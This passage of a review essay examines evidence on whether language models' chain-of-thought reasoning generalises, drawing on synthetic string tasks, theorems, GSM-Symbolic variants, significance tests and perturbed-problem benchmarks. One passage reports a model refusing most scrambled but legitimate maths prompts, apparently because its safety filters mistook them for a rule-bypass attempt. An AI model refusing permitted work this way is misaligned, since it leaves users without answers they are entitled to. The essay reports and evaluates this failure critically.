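| SHIFT, ROT only | ROT, SHIFT | 0% | 100% |

The chain can always be right while the answer is almost always wrong because a two-step task has only one intermediate string. The model gets that string by performing the first operation, and makes its mistake afterwards. In one published failure, a model trained only on ROT followed by SHIFT had to apply ROT twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then named SHIFT as the remaining operation and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

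According to Zhao and colleagues, the model copies the most similar path from its training. The training data make this easy because, when ROT, ROT is held out, SHIFT always follows ROT in the three remaining tasks. A model that learns "after ROT comes SHIFT" can ignore the second label after ROT and make no mistakes in training, but it will fail on ROT, ROT. The same applies, with the operations exchanged, when SHIFT, SHIFT is held out. The training examples fit both the general rule "do what each label says" and this narrower one, and the models evidently learned something like the narrower one.

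The answers in the lower half of the table are right because ROT and SHIFT commute. ROT changes which letters are in the string and SHIFT changes where they are, so their order doesn't affect the result. A model trained only on ROT followed by SHIFT applies them in that order even when the labels are reversed. For APPL, it writes NCCY as the intermediate step where the task calls for PPLA, but still reaches the correct answer, CCYN. Using the labels would have helped this model even less in training, since they were identical in every example.

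Zhao and colleagues call such chains unfaithful, but the model probably did apply ROT first. If so, it followed the wrong instructions, and its chain accurately describes what it did.

To check this explanation, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string. The order of reversal and SHIFT changes the result. APPL becomes ALPP if SHIFT comes first and PPAL if reversal comes first. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got 0% of chains and 0% of answers right. This confirms that the earlier 100% came from the arithmetic of the two original operations rather than from understanding the new task.

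These experiments are a clear counterexample to the argument from consistency. The wrong chains look just like the right ones, and each line follows from the one before by one of the two operations. For example, SHIFT turns UHFC into HFCU. Someone who judged the models by whether their chains were orderly and coherent would rate them the same on a task they always solve and on one they almost never solve.

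The failure was also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the missing task when Zhao and colleagues continued training them on data in which about 1.5 in 10,000 examples showed it. A handful of strings would not be enough to teach an operation on all strings, so the models must already have been able to apply ROT and SHIFT generally, and lacked evidence that ROT could follow ROT. Zhao and colleagues, however, see the extra training as merely a patch that slightly widens the model's training distribution.

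### A limit on error is not a prediction of failure

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why accuracy falls as a test moves away from the training data. In their notation, *B* is the largest possible error on one item, *n* is the number of training examples and 1 − δ is the level of confidence:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B* × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

The important quantity is Δ, the total-variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of items. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. Suppose a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the model makes no mistakes in training, and 10% of the test items are of a new kind. Then Δ is 0.1, and the test error is at most 20% plus a last term, which is only 0.4 percentage points for 100,000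 examples and 95% confidence.

When every test item is new, as in the composition test, Δ is 1 and the theorem limits the error to 200%. Every possible model satisfies this limit, including one that solves everything, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The theorem guarantees success only when Δ is small, and it doesn't predict failure when Δ is large. Total-variation distance also doesn't measure how test items differ from training items. If a tester holds back half of all strings from training and tests only on those, Δ is again 1, although a model that has learned ROT should have no trouble with them.

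The proof also has a gap. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires that the model not depend on the sample used to measure its error, but a trained model has been fitted to that sample. A model that memorised its training examples would have zero training error but could still do badly on new examples from the same distribution.

A further theorem in the same paper does predict that the probability of success falls exponentially above some threshold of novelty. But the proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which is already most of the conclusion. The case for the mirage therefore depends on the experiments, not the mathematics.

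### Adding up the errors of known steps

A different theorem puts a useful limit on error for the same kind of task. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has learned individual steps but has never seen the complete task, neither as a worked chain nor as a question with its answer. The model applies the same learned step-taker again and again, each time to the result of the previous step. For a task of *T* steps they prove:

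error on the whole task ≤ *c* × (error on step 1 + error on step 2 + … + error on step *T*)

The error on each step is the error the model makes when all earlier steps were right. The factor *c* depends on the number of tokens in a step but not on the number of steps. The theorem includes *c* because it measures error by the probability a model gives to the right token. If we count each step as right or wrong instead, the same reasoning works without *c*. A wrong final answer requires at least one mistake, and the model was working from correct results until the first one. The chance of a wrong answer therefore cannot exceed the sum of the chances of a first mistake at each step.

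If a task combines ten familiar steps in a way the model has never seen, and each step goes wrong 0.5% of the time, then by Liang and colleagues' limit the whole task goes wrong at most 5% of the time. (The figure is 4.9% if the errors are independent and none of them cancel.) Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives an uninformative limit of 200% for the same task, because it treats the whole chain as a single unfamiliar object. Liang and colleagues' limit also becomes uninformative when the steps are unreliable, reaching 100% for ten steps that each fail 10% of the time.

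They also show that no better general formula of this kind is possible. In a task they construct, any mistake permanently changes the result, and the error on the whole task is at least half the sum of the step errors, as long as that sum is no more than 1. The growth in error with length is therefore real for some tasks, not just a result of a cautious proof.

The theorem requires the text available to the model at each step, which Liang and colleagues call the state, to contain everything the next step needs. If the chain for a letter puzzle gave the current string but not the remaining operations, the model could not determine the next operation once the original question was no longer available.

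The steps must also be familiar. Each step that differs from those in training adds a term to the error limit, equal to the largest change in error that the difference could cause. In the ten-step example, if one step now involves longer strings and this could raise its error by up to 20 percentage points, the limit on the whole task's error rises from 5% to 25%. This extra term is the part of the theory that relates to the failures in DataAlchemy.

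### Atom-Task and school mathematics

Liang and colleagues tested their theory on Atom-Task, which, like DataAlchemy, consists of operations on strings of symbols. It has six Greek letters and five operations: reversing the string, replacing each letter with its fixed partner, doubling each letter, removing repeats and moving the first letter to the end. Given the list "duplicate, reverse, substitute" and the string αβγ, the model should write ααββγγ, then γγββαα, then δδααββ. In the full version of the chain, every step also lists the operations that remain.

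They started with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on their own examples. Each training set in the table below contained about 5,000 steps in total, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with chains | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
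| Three-step tasks, with chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step tasks, with chains | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three-step tasks, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three- and five-step tasks, answers only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

A model that had practised tasks of at most three steps solved 79% of nine-step tasks when it used reasoning chains and 5% when it did not. There are almost 2 million possible sequences of nine operations and only 125 of three, so the model cannot have been recalling whole tasks from the fine-tuning data.

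However, individual steps were less reliable in longer tasks. An accuracy of 99.3% on three steps corresponds to an error of about 0.2% per step, and at that rate the model would have solved 98% of the nine-step tasks. Its actual score corresponds to an error of about 2.5% per step. The steps may have become harder because repeated doubling produces long strings and the list of remaining operations is longer than any in training. Of the three training sets with chains, the one with single steps gave the worst results. It is closest to the setting of the theorem, but a model trained on it never practises keeping track of a list.

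The closest equivalent to DataAlchemy's composition test left one operation out of all the longer training examples, so the model was trained on that operation only in isolation. Its scores on nine-step tasks ranged from 67% when that operation was doubling to 87% when it was reversal. A model trained without reasoning chains scored 6% in the reversal case.

Liang and colleagues also removed the list of remaining operations and the input string from each step of the chain. Average accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three steps, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven. The theory predicts this if the model increasingly loses its place. The size of the effect is uncertain because results for one of the operations varied widely across the three runs after the change, averaging 61% with a standard deviation of 20 points.

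For a test in ordinary language, the researchers used GSM8K, the set of school maths word problems on which Wei and colleagues first showed the benefit of reasoning chains. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 solved problems from another collection, MetaMathQA.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | With chains | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

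They then chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen. This is weaker support than it looks, because Liang and colleagues describe the two collections as belonging to the same family, and both models had seen unknown amounts of school arithmetic before the experiment. Atom-Task has a similar limitation, since a pretrained model has surely seen reversed lists before. In both cases the researchers know what the fine-tuning data contained, but not everything the model had learned earlier.

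### Rewards for answers alone

Both experiments trained models to imitate correct chains. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used rewards correct answers instead, so in principle the model could learn any method that scores well. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which this kind of training leads to a general stepwise method.

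Their task resembles finding the end of a railway line. The input lists the links between neighbouring stations on two separate lines, in no particular order, followed by a starting station. The model can name any number of stations, and the run ends when it names either terminus. It receives a reward if that terminus is on the line it started on. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, under a widely accepted assumption about computational complexity, that a network of fixed depth cannot always give the answer in a single step. A single layer is enough if the model can take intermediate steps. The reward does not depend on the route, so a model that mostly moves backwards before reaching the correct terminus receives as much as one that goes straight there.

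The outcome depends on whether the training data include starting stations close to the terminus. If a fixed share of the examples start close to it, the model learns to move forward at every step with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and this works from any distance. The training time needed grows with the square of the line's length. If every example starts far away, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length.

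This is because the untrained model moves partly at random and sometimes jumps to the other line, after which it is equally likely to finish at either terminus. On a long journey it will almost certainly jump, so its chance of a reward stays near one half, and slightly better steps don't noticeably change it. On a short journey, slightly better steps noticeably raise that chance, and training can build on the improvement.

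The proof covers only a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention and a slight initial preference for moving forward. To see whether the idea extends further, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding it for correct answers. In these systems, solving for one variable requires solving for others first. They graded the problems by complexity and tested the model on complexity 15.

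| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| An even mixture of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| An even mixture of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on exactly the kind of problem in the test was much less effective than training on a range of easier ones. A separate comparison, which kept the number of complexity levels equal, showed that the easy problems helped not only by adding variety. Training on very easy problems alone was not enough either. On a version of the task with a single line of dependencies, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the variables back to a known value and then calculating forwards. That is good evidence of strategy consistency, and in this case the strategy extended to harder problems.

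*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also used fully controlled synthetic data. It found that reasoning carried over to new contexts only if the pre-training data included at least a little material from those contexts. Reinforcement learning seems able to make a weak ability dependable, but both studies suggest that it needs some existing ability to build on.

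### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Models do not always do better when they write more. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write out a proof with models that answer at once. They generated over 23 million statements of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then"), each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned several families of pretrained models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

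A broad task has many different statements of a given size, and a deep task requires many steps for each statement. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad and relatively shallow sets, particularly the larger models. The models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets. The gap was widest on the deepest set, which contains variations on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two). A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly beat its proof-writing counterpart by as much as 50 percentage points on that set.

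The proof-writing models made fewer mistakes about what was true or false. Their main problem on the deep tasks was that many proofs never ended, so the model gave no verdict. In the DataAlchemy failure, by contrast, the chain finished neatly but used the wrong operation. Tong and colleagues also replayed the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and found that some correct verdicts lacked a valid proof.

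The direct models' lead does not show that they had a more general method. With only two possible answers, a model can score well without proving anything by using a shortcut that works for one narrow family of statements. The researchers also gave every proof-writing model fixed proofs to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model develop its own way of working, including when to stop. The result does show that a chain has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that the drawbacks can outweigh the benefits when a task is long and uniform enough.

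### Why the results differ

| Study | Variety in training | What the chain records | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Three two-step tasks | The string and the next operation | The fourth two-step task | 0.01% |
| Liang and colleagues | Five operations in many three-step orders | The string and all remaining operations | Nine-step orders | 79.3% |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Complexities 1 to 10 | Whatever the model chooses to write | Complexity 15 | 91.6% |
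| Tong and colleagues, pigeonhole set | One narrow family of statements | A complete formal proof | Longer proofs | Up to 50 points behind direct answers |

The tests differ in difficulty and in what they measure. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, distinguish new combinations of known parts, longer inputs, and solutions that need more steps. Most of the tests change more than one of these at a time, but the comparison still rules out some explanations.

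The model in DataAlchemy fails by writing down the wrong operation. Poor state tracking cannot explain this, because the model's chains record both the current string and the next operation. A complete record helps a model that can use it, as in Atom-Task, but the model still needs a rule for what to write in it.

The variety of the training tasks explains more. With three tasks out of four, a model can succeed by learning rules such as "after ROT comes SHIFT". With five operations in many different orders, such rules have so many exceptions that following the labels becomes simpler. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* that this can happen without pretraining. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on combinations of synthetic operations. The networks generalised from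 a small sample of combinations to exponentially more new ones, and did better when they wrote out the intermediate results. However, when the training data favoured certain orders, the networks failed on some of the others, which is a milder form of the problem in DataAlchemy.

Research on grammar leads to the same conclusion. In a standard test, a model is trained on phrases such as "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a sentence and must then interpret one as the subject. Small transformers had done badly at this, and many researchers blamed the architecture. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) improved performance by adding more ways of building noun phrases to the training data. The improvement depended on the number of different constructions. They confirmed the pattern on more than a hundred versions of a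 simpler task, where variety helped with new structures as much as with new words.

Moisio and colleagues also discuss whether such tests are fair. Under one strict definition, a training set is fair only if it shows every operation applied to every kind of input used with it in the test. DataAlchemy's composition test would probably fail this standard, since no training example applies ROT twice. Moisio and colleagues consider the definition too strict. A good reason to agree is that most people who had seen three of the four tasks would guess the fourth, but people already expect a label to mean the same thing wherever it appears. A network trained from scratch would have to learn this from its data.

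This also removes the apparent conflict between the two theorems. In DataAlchemy, the first step includes copying the second label into the chain, and the model has never done that for two ROTs in a row. By the standards of Liang and colleagues, this is an unfamiliar step and not just a new combination of familiar ones, so their formula includes the extra term for a changed step, which can be large enough to allow complete failure. A step that looks familiar to an observer may be new to the model, and only someone who knows the training data can tell.

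Small changes in how training facts are presented can matter for the same reason. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a small model to combine two facts without writing out a chain. It could combine facts it had practised combining, but not facts it had only learned separately. When they presented all the training facts in the position where the model would later need to look them up, it could also combine the separately learned facts, with no change to the network and no examples of the new combinations.

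### Toy models and large ones

Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that DataAlchemy has little to do with the reasoning of large models. His main objection is that real reasoning models weigh alternatives in words, and often change direction after writing "wait". A chain that turns APPL into NCCY offers no alternatives to weigh, so he calls it computation rather than reasoning. He also considers a network of about 600,000 parameters too small, because models only became capable of useful reasoning at a much larger scale. He points out that Zhao and colleagues did not test people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

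The comparison with people matters much more for whether models "really" reason than for whether orderly chains are a reliable sign of success on new tasks, since they could be a poor sign in people as well. The point about language is stronger, because a model that can detect a contradiction and start again can recover from a wrong first guess, and nothing in DataAlchemy's training would teach that.

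Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They repeated the experiments with networks from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, all trained from scratch, and accuracy fell in much the same way. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on DataAlchemy. Both reached 100% on the tasks in their fine-tuning data. On new compositions, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. When an operation was missing from the fine-tuning data, both scored essentially zero.

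Neither size nor pretraining alone prevents the failure. Liang and colleagues got good results from a smaller model of the same Qwen3 family, using fine-tuning that was more varied and much lighter. Their model made three passes over a few thousand examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues' model was shown examples about 3 million times. Long training on a few fixed patterns could well make a large model apply those patterns everywhere, whatever it could do before.

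The 14-billion-parameter result is therefore good evidence that narrow training produces narrow behaviour even in a model first trained on broad data, but much weaker evidence about how that model reasons without the retraining. Before fine-tuning, both models gave random answers to DataAlchemy problems, but the published examples identify the operations only by labels such as F1 and F2, which are meaningless to a model that has never seen them. Explaining each of the two operations in a sentence, and then asking the original model to apply one of them twice, would be a fairer test of its abilities.

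## The same problem reworded or renumbered

Researchers cannot list the training data of most large models, so they often test the models for variant consistency, using altered copies of well-known problems. If the reasoning needed is unchanged, a general method should still work, but a memorised answer or a solution tied to particular wording should fail.

The first row below is a shortened problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), the best-known study of this kind. The other rows are illustrations. In every version, the solver subtracts three quantities from a total.

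| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of balls, which brings the total to 238 toys. How many balls were in the tube? | 90 |
| New name | Marta has 71 blocks … | 90 |
| New numbers | Valeria has 23 blocks, 18 stuffed animals and 12 rings. The balls bring the total to 70. | 17 |
| Irrelevant clause | … Five of the blocks are smaller than the others. | 90 |
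| New story | A museum owns 71 vases, 47 coins and 30 masks. A gift of paintings brings the total to 238 objects. | 90 |
| Letters reversed in each word | airelaV sah 17 skcolb … | 90 |

A model can fail on one of these versions even when its reasoning is sound. It may not answer, or it may misread the problem or make an arithmetic mistake. Suppose it chooses the right steps 95% of the time on both the originals and the variants, but makes arithmetic mistakes on 2% of the originals and 8% of the variants, which have larger numbers. Its accuracy would be 93% on the originals and 87% on the variants, even though it chooses the right steps equally often on both.

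### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh's team, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the GSM8K school word problems into templates. Each template marks the names and numbers that can change and sets conditions on them, for example that a division must give a whole number. The team generated 50 variants from each template, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, normally with prompts that began with eight worked examples.

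Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new sets. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for some small models, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had been in the training data, and that models imitate reasoning steps they have seen instead of reasoning logically.

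Scores also varied among the 50 sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The paper treats this as a sign of fragility, but random errors would produce a similar spread. If a model is right 79% of the time, independently on each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79% on the variants, with a standard deviation of only 3.0.

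The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the toy problem, a model with this weakness might subtract the five smaller blocks and answer 85. The models still struggled when the prompt included several worked examples of the same question, or examples with similar irrelevant information.

### Testing the drops for significance

The comparison in GSM-Symbolic rests on only 100 original problems. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of a few points could easily be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They analysed the answers of each model with a mixed-effects model:

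log-odds of a right answer = *a* + *b* × variant + *u* of the question

"Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, so *b* measures the effect of the change. The odds ratio, e^*b*, is the factor by which the change multiplies the odds of a right answer. For Gemma 2 9B it was 0.43. If the model had an 80% chance of solving an original (odds of 4 to 1), it would have a 63% chance of solving a variant (odds of 1.72 to 1).

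The random effect *u* gives each question and its 50 variants a shared level of difficulty, so that 50 answers to near-copies do not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. To measure the uncertainty in *b*, the researchers repeated the calculation 2,000 times on random samples of the questions, always keeping a question together with its variants.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | p-value corrected for 20 tests |
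|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 90.0% | 87.6% | 0.378 | 1.000 |

The drop was significant at the usual 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. Twenty tests at that level would produce about one false alarm if the changes had no effect. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

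This doesn't show that the other models handled the variants well. All but one of the 20 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. For Gemma 2 27B Instruct, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so the data are compatible with both a severe drop and an improvement. The variants do seem harder for small models of that period, but 100 originals are too few to show which models are really worse at them.

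### Larger numbers and other prompts

The variants may be harder partly because their numbers are larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the original problems and the variants and found a clear shift towards larger ones. The share of numbers at or below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

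They then added number size to the statistical model, measured for each question as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text. The sum is about 7.4 for Valeria's toys. Under the original prompt, larger numbers predicted more errors for four of the eight models with significant drops. After controlling for number size, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

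Gemma 2B's drop was no longer statistically significant, with the p-value rising from 0.030 to 0.081, but its odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so number size explains little of the drop. Number size explains more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59.

The researchers also gave the eight models four other prompts. One reworded the solutions in the worked examples, and another divided them into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The remaining two asked for a Python program, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of the four. The details suggest different causes in different models:

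- Phi-2 still did worse on the variants under both prompts in ordinary language, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler program prompt it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Its main difficulty was apparently arithmetic.
- Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 82.0% and 75.1% under the original prompt but 78.0% and 77.7% under the one with headings. Its score fell on the originals and rose on the variants, as one would expect if the standard prompt had helped it recall memorised solutions. A change of four questions out of 100 could also be chance.
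- Llama 3 8B solved 55% of the originals under the original prompt but only 21% when the examples were reworded, and it often returned nothing at all. In this case the difference between originals and variants became non-significant because the model did badly on both.

One response can also contain several errors. On the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and wrote that the question contained an error.

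Running a model's code removes some arithmetic errors but can introduce other kinds of error. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models the same problems as stories, word equations and symbolic equations. When required to write Python code, some models showed abilities they had not shown in direct answers, but some programs failed to run or broke the required format. Even when the programs worked, success often depended on how the problem was presented.

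Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops in GSM-Symbolic. They also left out the original study's four proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview) and tested no newer ones. Their results weaken the claim that new names and numbers reveal a general inability to reason, but do not address the 65% figure.

### Stronger models and faulty questions

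For a newer model, new names and numbers made little difference to accuracy. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, each paired with its original. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants. It went from right to wrong on 18 pairs and from wrong to right on 5. If the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the pairs came from only 100 templates, so the evidence for a real drop is weaker than the 1% figure suggests. Having the model write code did not reduce the drop, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

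Some of the remaining errors may be in the dataset. In one question, a flower bed is 111 feet long, each plant is 12 inches wide and there must be 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already has 17 plants and buys the rest at $6 each. The answer key gives $342, while the model repeatedly answered about $162. The key evidently divides 111 by 1.5, which gives 74 plants but leaves out their width. Dividing by 2.5 feet, the width of a plant plus a gap, gives 44 plants and the model's answer. Strictly, 45 plants fit, because the last one needs no gap after it. Kutakh counted the model's answer as wrong, although it follows the question more closely than the key does.

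*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another faulty template, whose variants require the value of a whole catch of four or six fish but give the weights of only three. Generating variants automatically can thus turn a solvable problem into one with no answer.

Their own method changes the story but keeps the numbers. A language model either invents a new question to fit an existing solution or rewrites the original in another setting, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. Automatic checks and human reviewers then remove faulty questions. The team ran 14 model configurations, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least five times on each question.

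| Version of the 100 GSM8K problems | Average drop in accuracy | Configurations with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 1.2 points | 0 of 14 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 points | 7 of 14 |
| New stories, before the difficulty filter | 2.3 points | 11 of 14 |
| New stories, with the middle filter setting | 4.0 points | 14 of 14 |
| New stories, with the strictest filter | 12.0 points | 14 of 14 |
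| Mixed changes, including new operations and distractors (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 points | 14 of 14 |

The three results for new stories come from the same collection of questions. Singh and colleagues used three other models to find easy variants. At the strictest setting, they removed every question that all three had solved, which reduced the collection from 685 questions to 111. They did not filter the originals in the same way, so the filter lowers the scores on the new stories, much as it does in Humanity's First Exam. The 2.3-point drop before filtering is therefore the best estimate of the effect of a new story, and the 12-point drop is mostly due to the filter.

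Some new stories also slightly change the reasoning required. In an easier version of one problem, Arjun spends all but $11 of his $1,100, while in a harder one Priya "spent $1100" and ends up with 1% of her money as change. Priya's problem requires an extra calculation and doesn't make clear whether the $1,100 includes the change.

One failure is much better evidence of memorisation. An original problem mixes grape drink with peach drink that is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres of water. In a faulty variant, which reviewers caught, the peach drink was 60% water, so the answer should have been 13.4. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick calculated with two-thirds, which equals the original's four-sixths but appears nowhere in the variant, and got 14. It then wrote ten muddled, inconclusive steps using the correct 60% and again answered 14. The model had apparently recalled the solution to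 the original.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on three test sets outside school mathematics, with two models. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on a set from 2022, hardly changed on one from 2024 and rose slightly on one from late 2025. This fits the idea that models have memorised older, more popular tests. However, one published variant from the 2022 set wrongly marks 2 to 8 pm as the period covering a happy hour from 2 to 5 pm and dinner from 5 to 10 pm. Errors like this could also account for the drop.

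### Harder mathematics and the role of chance

Models can differ more on competition mathematics, but the tests are small. *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. A model with 375 billion parameters fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem, and one with 7 billion fell from 80% to 70%, a loss of three. With a system that checked their reasoning in Lean, both models solved every problem in both versions. *Magenta* notes that changing the numbers would be a stronger test of contamination.

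In *MathAdv* (2026), experts rewrote theorem-proving problems without changing the underlying mathematics. Most models solved only the original version of a problem more often than they solved only the rewritten one. Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 solved only the original for several problems and never solved only the rewritten version. Random errors should go in both directions, so a one-sided pattern is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than a small difference in total scores. However, a handful of cases is too few to be conclusive.

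Chance matters even more when researchers take the worst result among several kinds of change. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) applies up to seven kinds of change to problems that a model always solves in their original form. It counts the success as robust if accuracy falls by at most 10 points under every kind of change, and as spurious if accuracy falls by 25 points or more under any one of them.

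This rule needs many attempts at each version to work well. Suppose a model solves every version of a problem with probability 0.9, and a tester gives it four attempts at each of seven changed versions. A single error in four attempts is a drop of 25 percentage points from a perfect score. The chance of at least one such drop is 1 − (0.9^4)^7, or 95%, so the tester would nearly always call the model's success spurious even though none of the changes affected its accuracy.

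### Problems in code

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, use much more drastic changes. They take AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and apply 13 transformations that a program can reverse exactly:

- Three change the words: inserting "not not", swapping terms for their opposites with a key, and wrapping terms in meaningless labels.
- Three mix the problem with a second one, alternating by line, word or character.
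- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word.
- Four arrange the text in a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

Each prompt includes instructions for recovering the original problem, except the prompts with double negations, which need no decoding. A person could follow the instructions with pen and paper, though it would take a while.

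The stronger proprietary models lost little accuracy, with average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54% and complete failure on some transformations. All the models handled the word substitutions relatively well, and the open ones did worst on grids and scrambled letters.

Layout made a large difference. When the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% and the open model Qwen3-30B solved 16%. When the text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen about 1%. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the difference must come from decoding the text. Breaking words into separate characters takes away the tokens that models normally work with.

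Golikov and colleagues argue that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the benchmark scores only the final answer. A model that decodes half the problems correctly and solves 90% of those scores 45%, even though its mathematics is strong. Asking for the decoded text separately would show how much of the loss comes from decoding and how much from solving.

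The limit of about 32,000 tokens per response also contributed to the failures. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B, an open model from Nvidia, averaged 27,000 tokens without solving anything, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. Qwen averaged only 13,000 tokens on the up-and-down grid, so at most about two-fifths of its attempts can have reached the limit, and the rest must have failed for other reasons.

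Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, close to that of the worst open models, but unlike theirs, its drop came from refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem.

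In a further experiment, the researchers left the problems in ordinary text but put several unrelated ones in each prompt and scored only the last. All the open models tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on that problem than when they were given it alone. The proprietary models held up better, although the researchers tested them only on single problems and sequences of four.

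Their explanation is that the chains for earlier problems interfere with later ones. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of earlier text when producing the next token. While some of the open models worked on the fourth problem, 10–16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers went to the three earlier ones. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not test whether reducing that attention restores accuracy. Some attempts also ran out of tokens before finishing the last problem. Either way, a model can fail on a problem it normally solves even when the problem is unchanged.

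### What still separates strong models from weak ones

Most of these tests apply a change at a single strength. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) grades each kind of change from level 1 to level 5, using the same 100 school problems as GSM-Symbolic. The scores below give more weight to questions whose text changed more:

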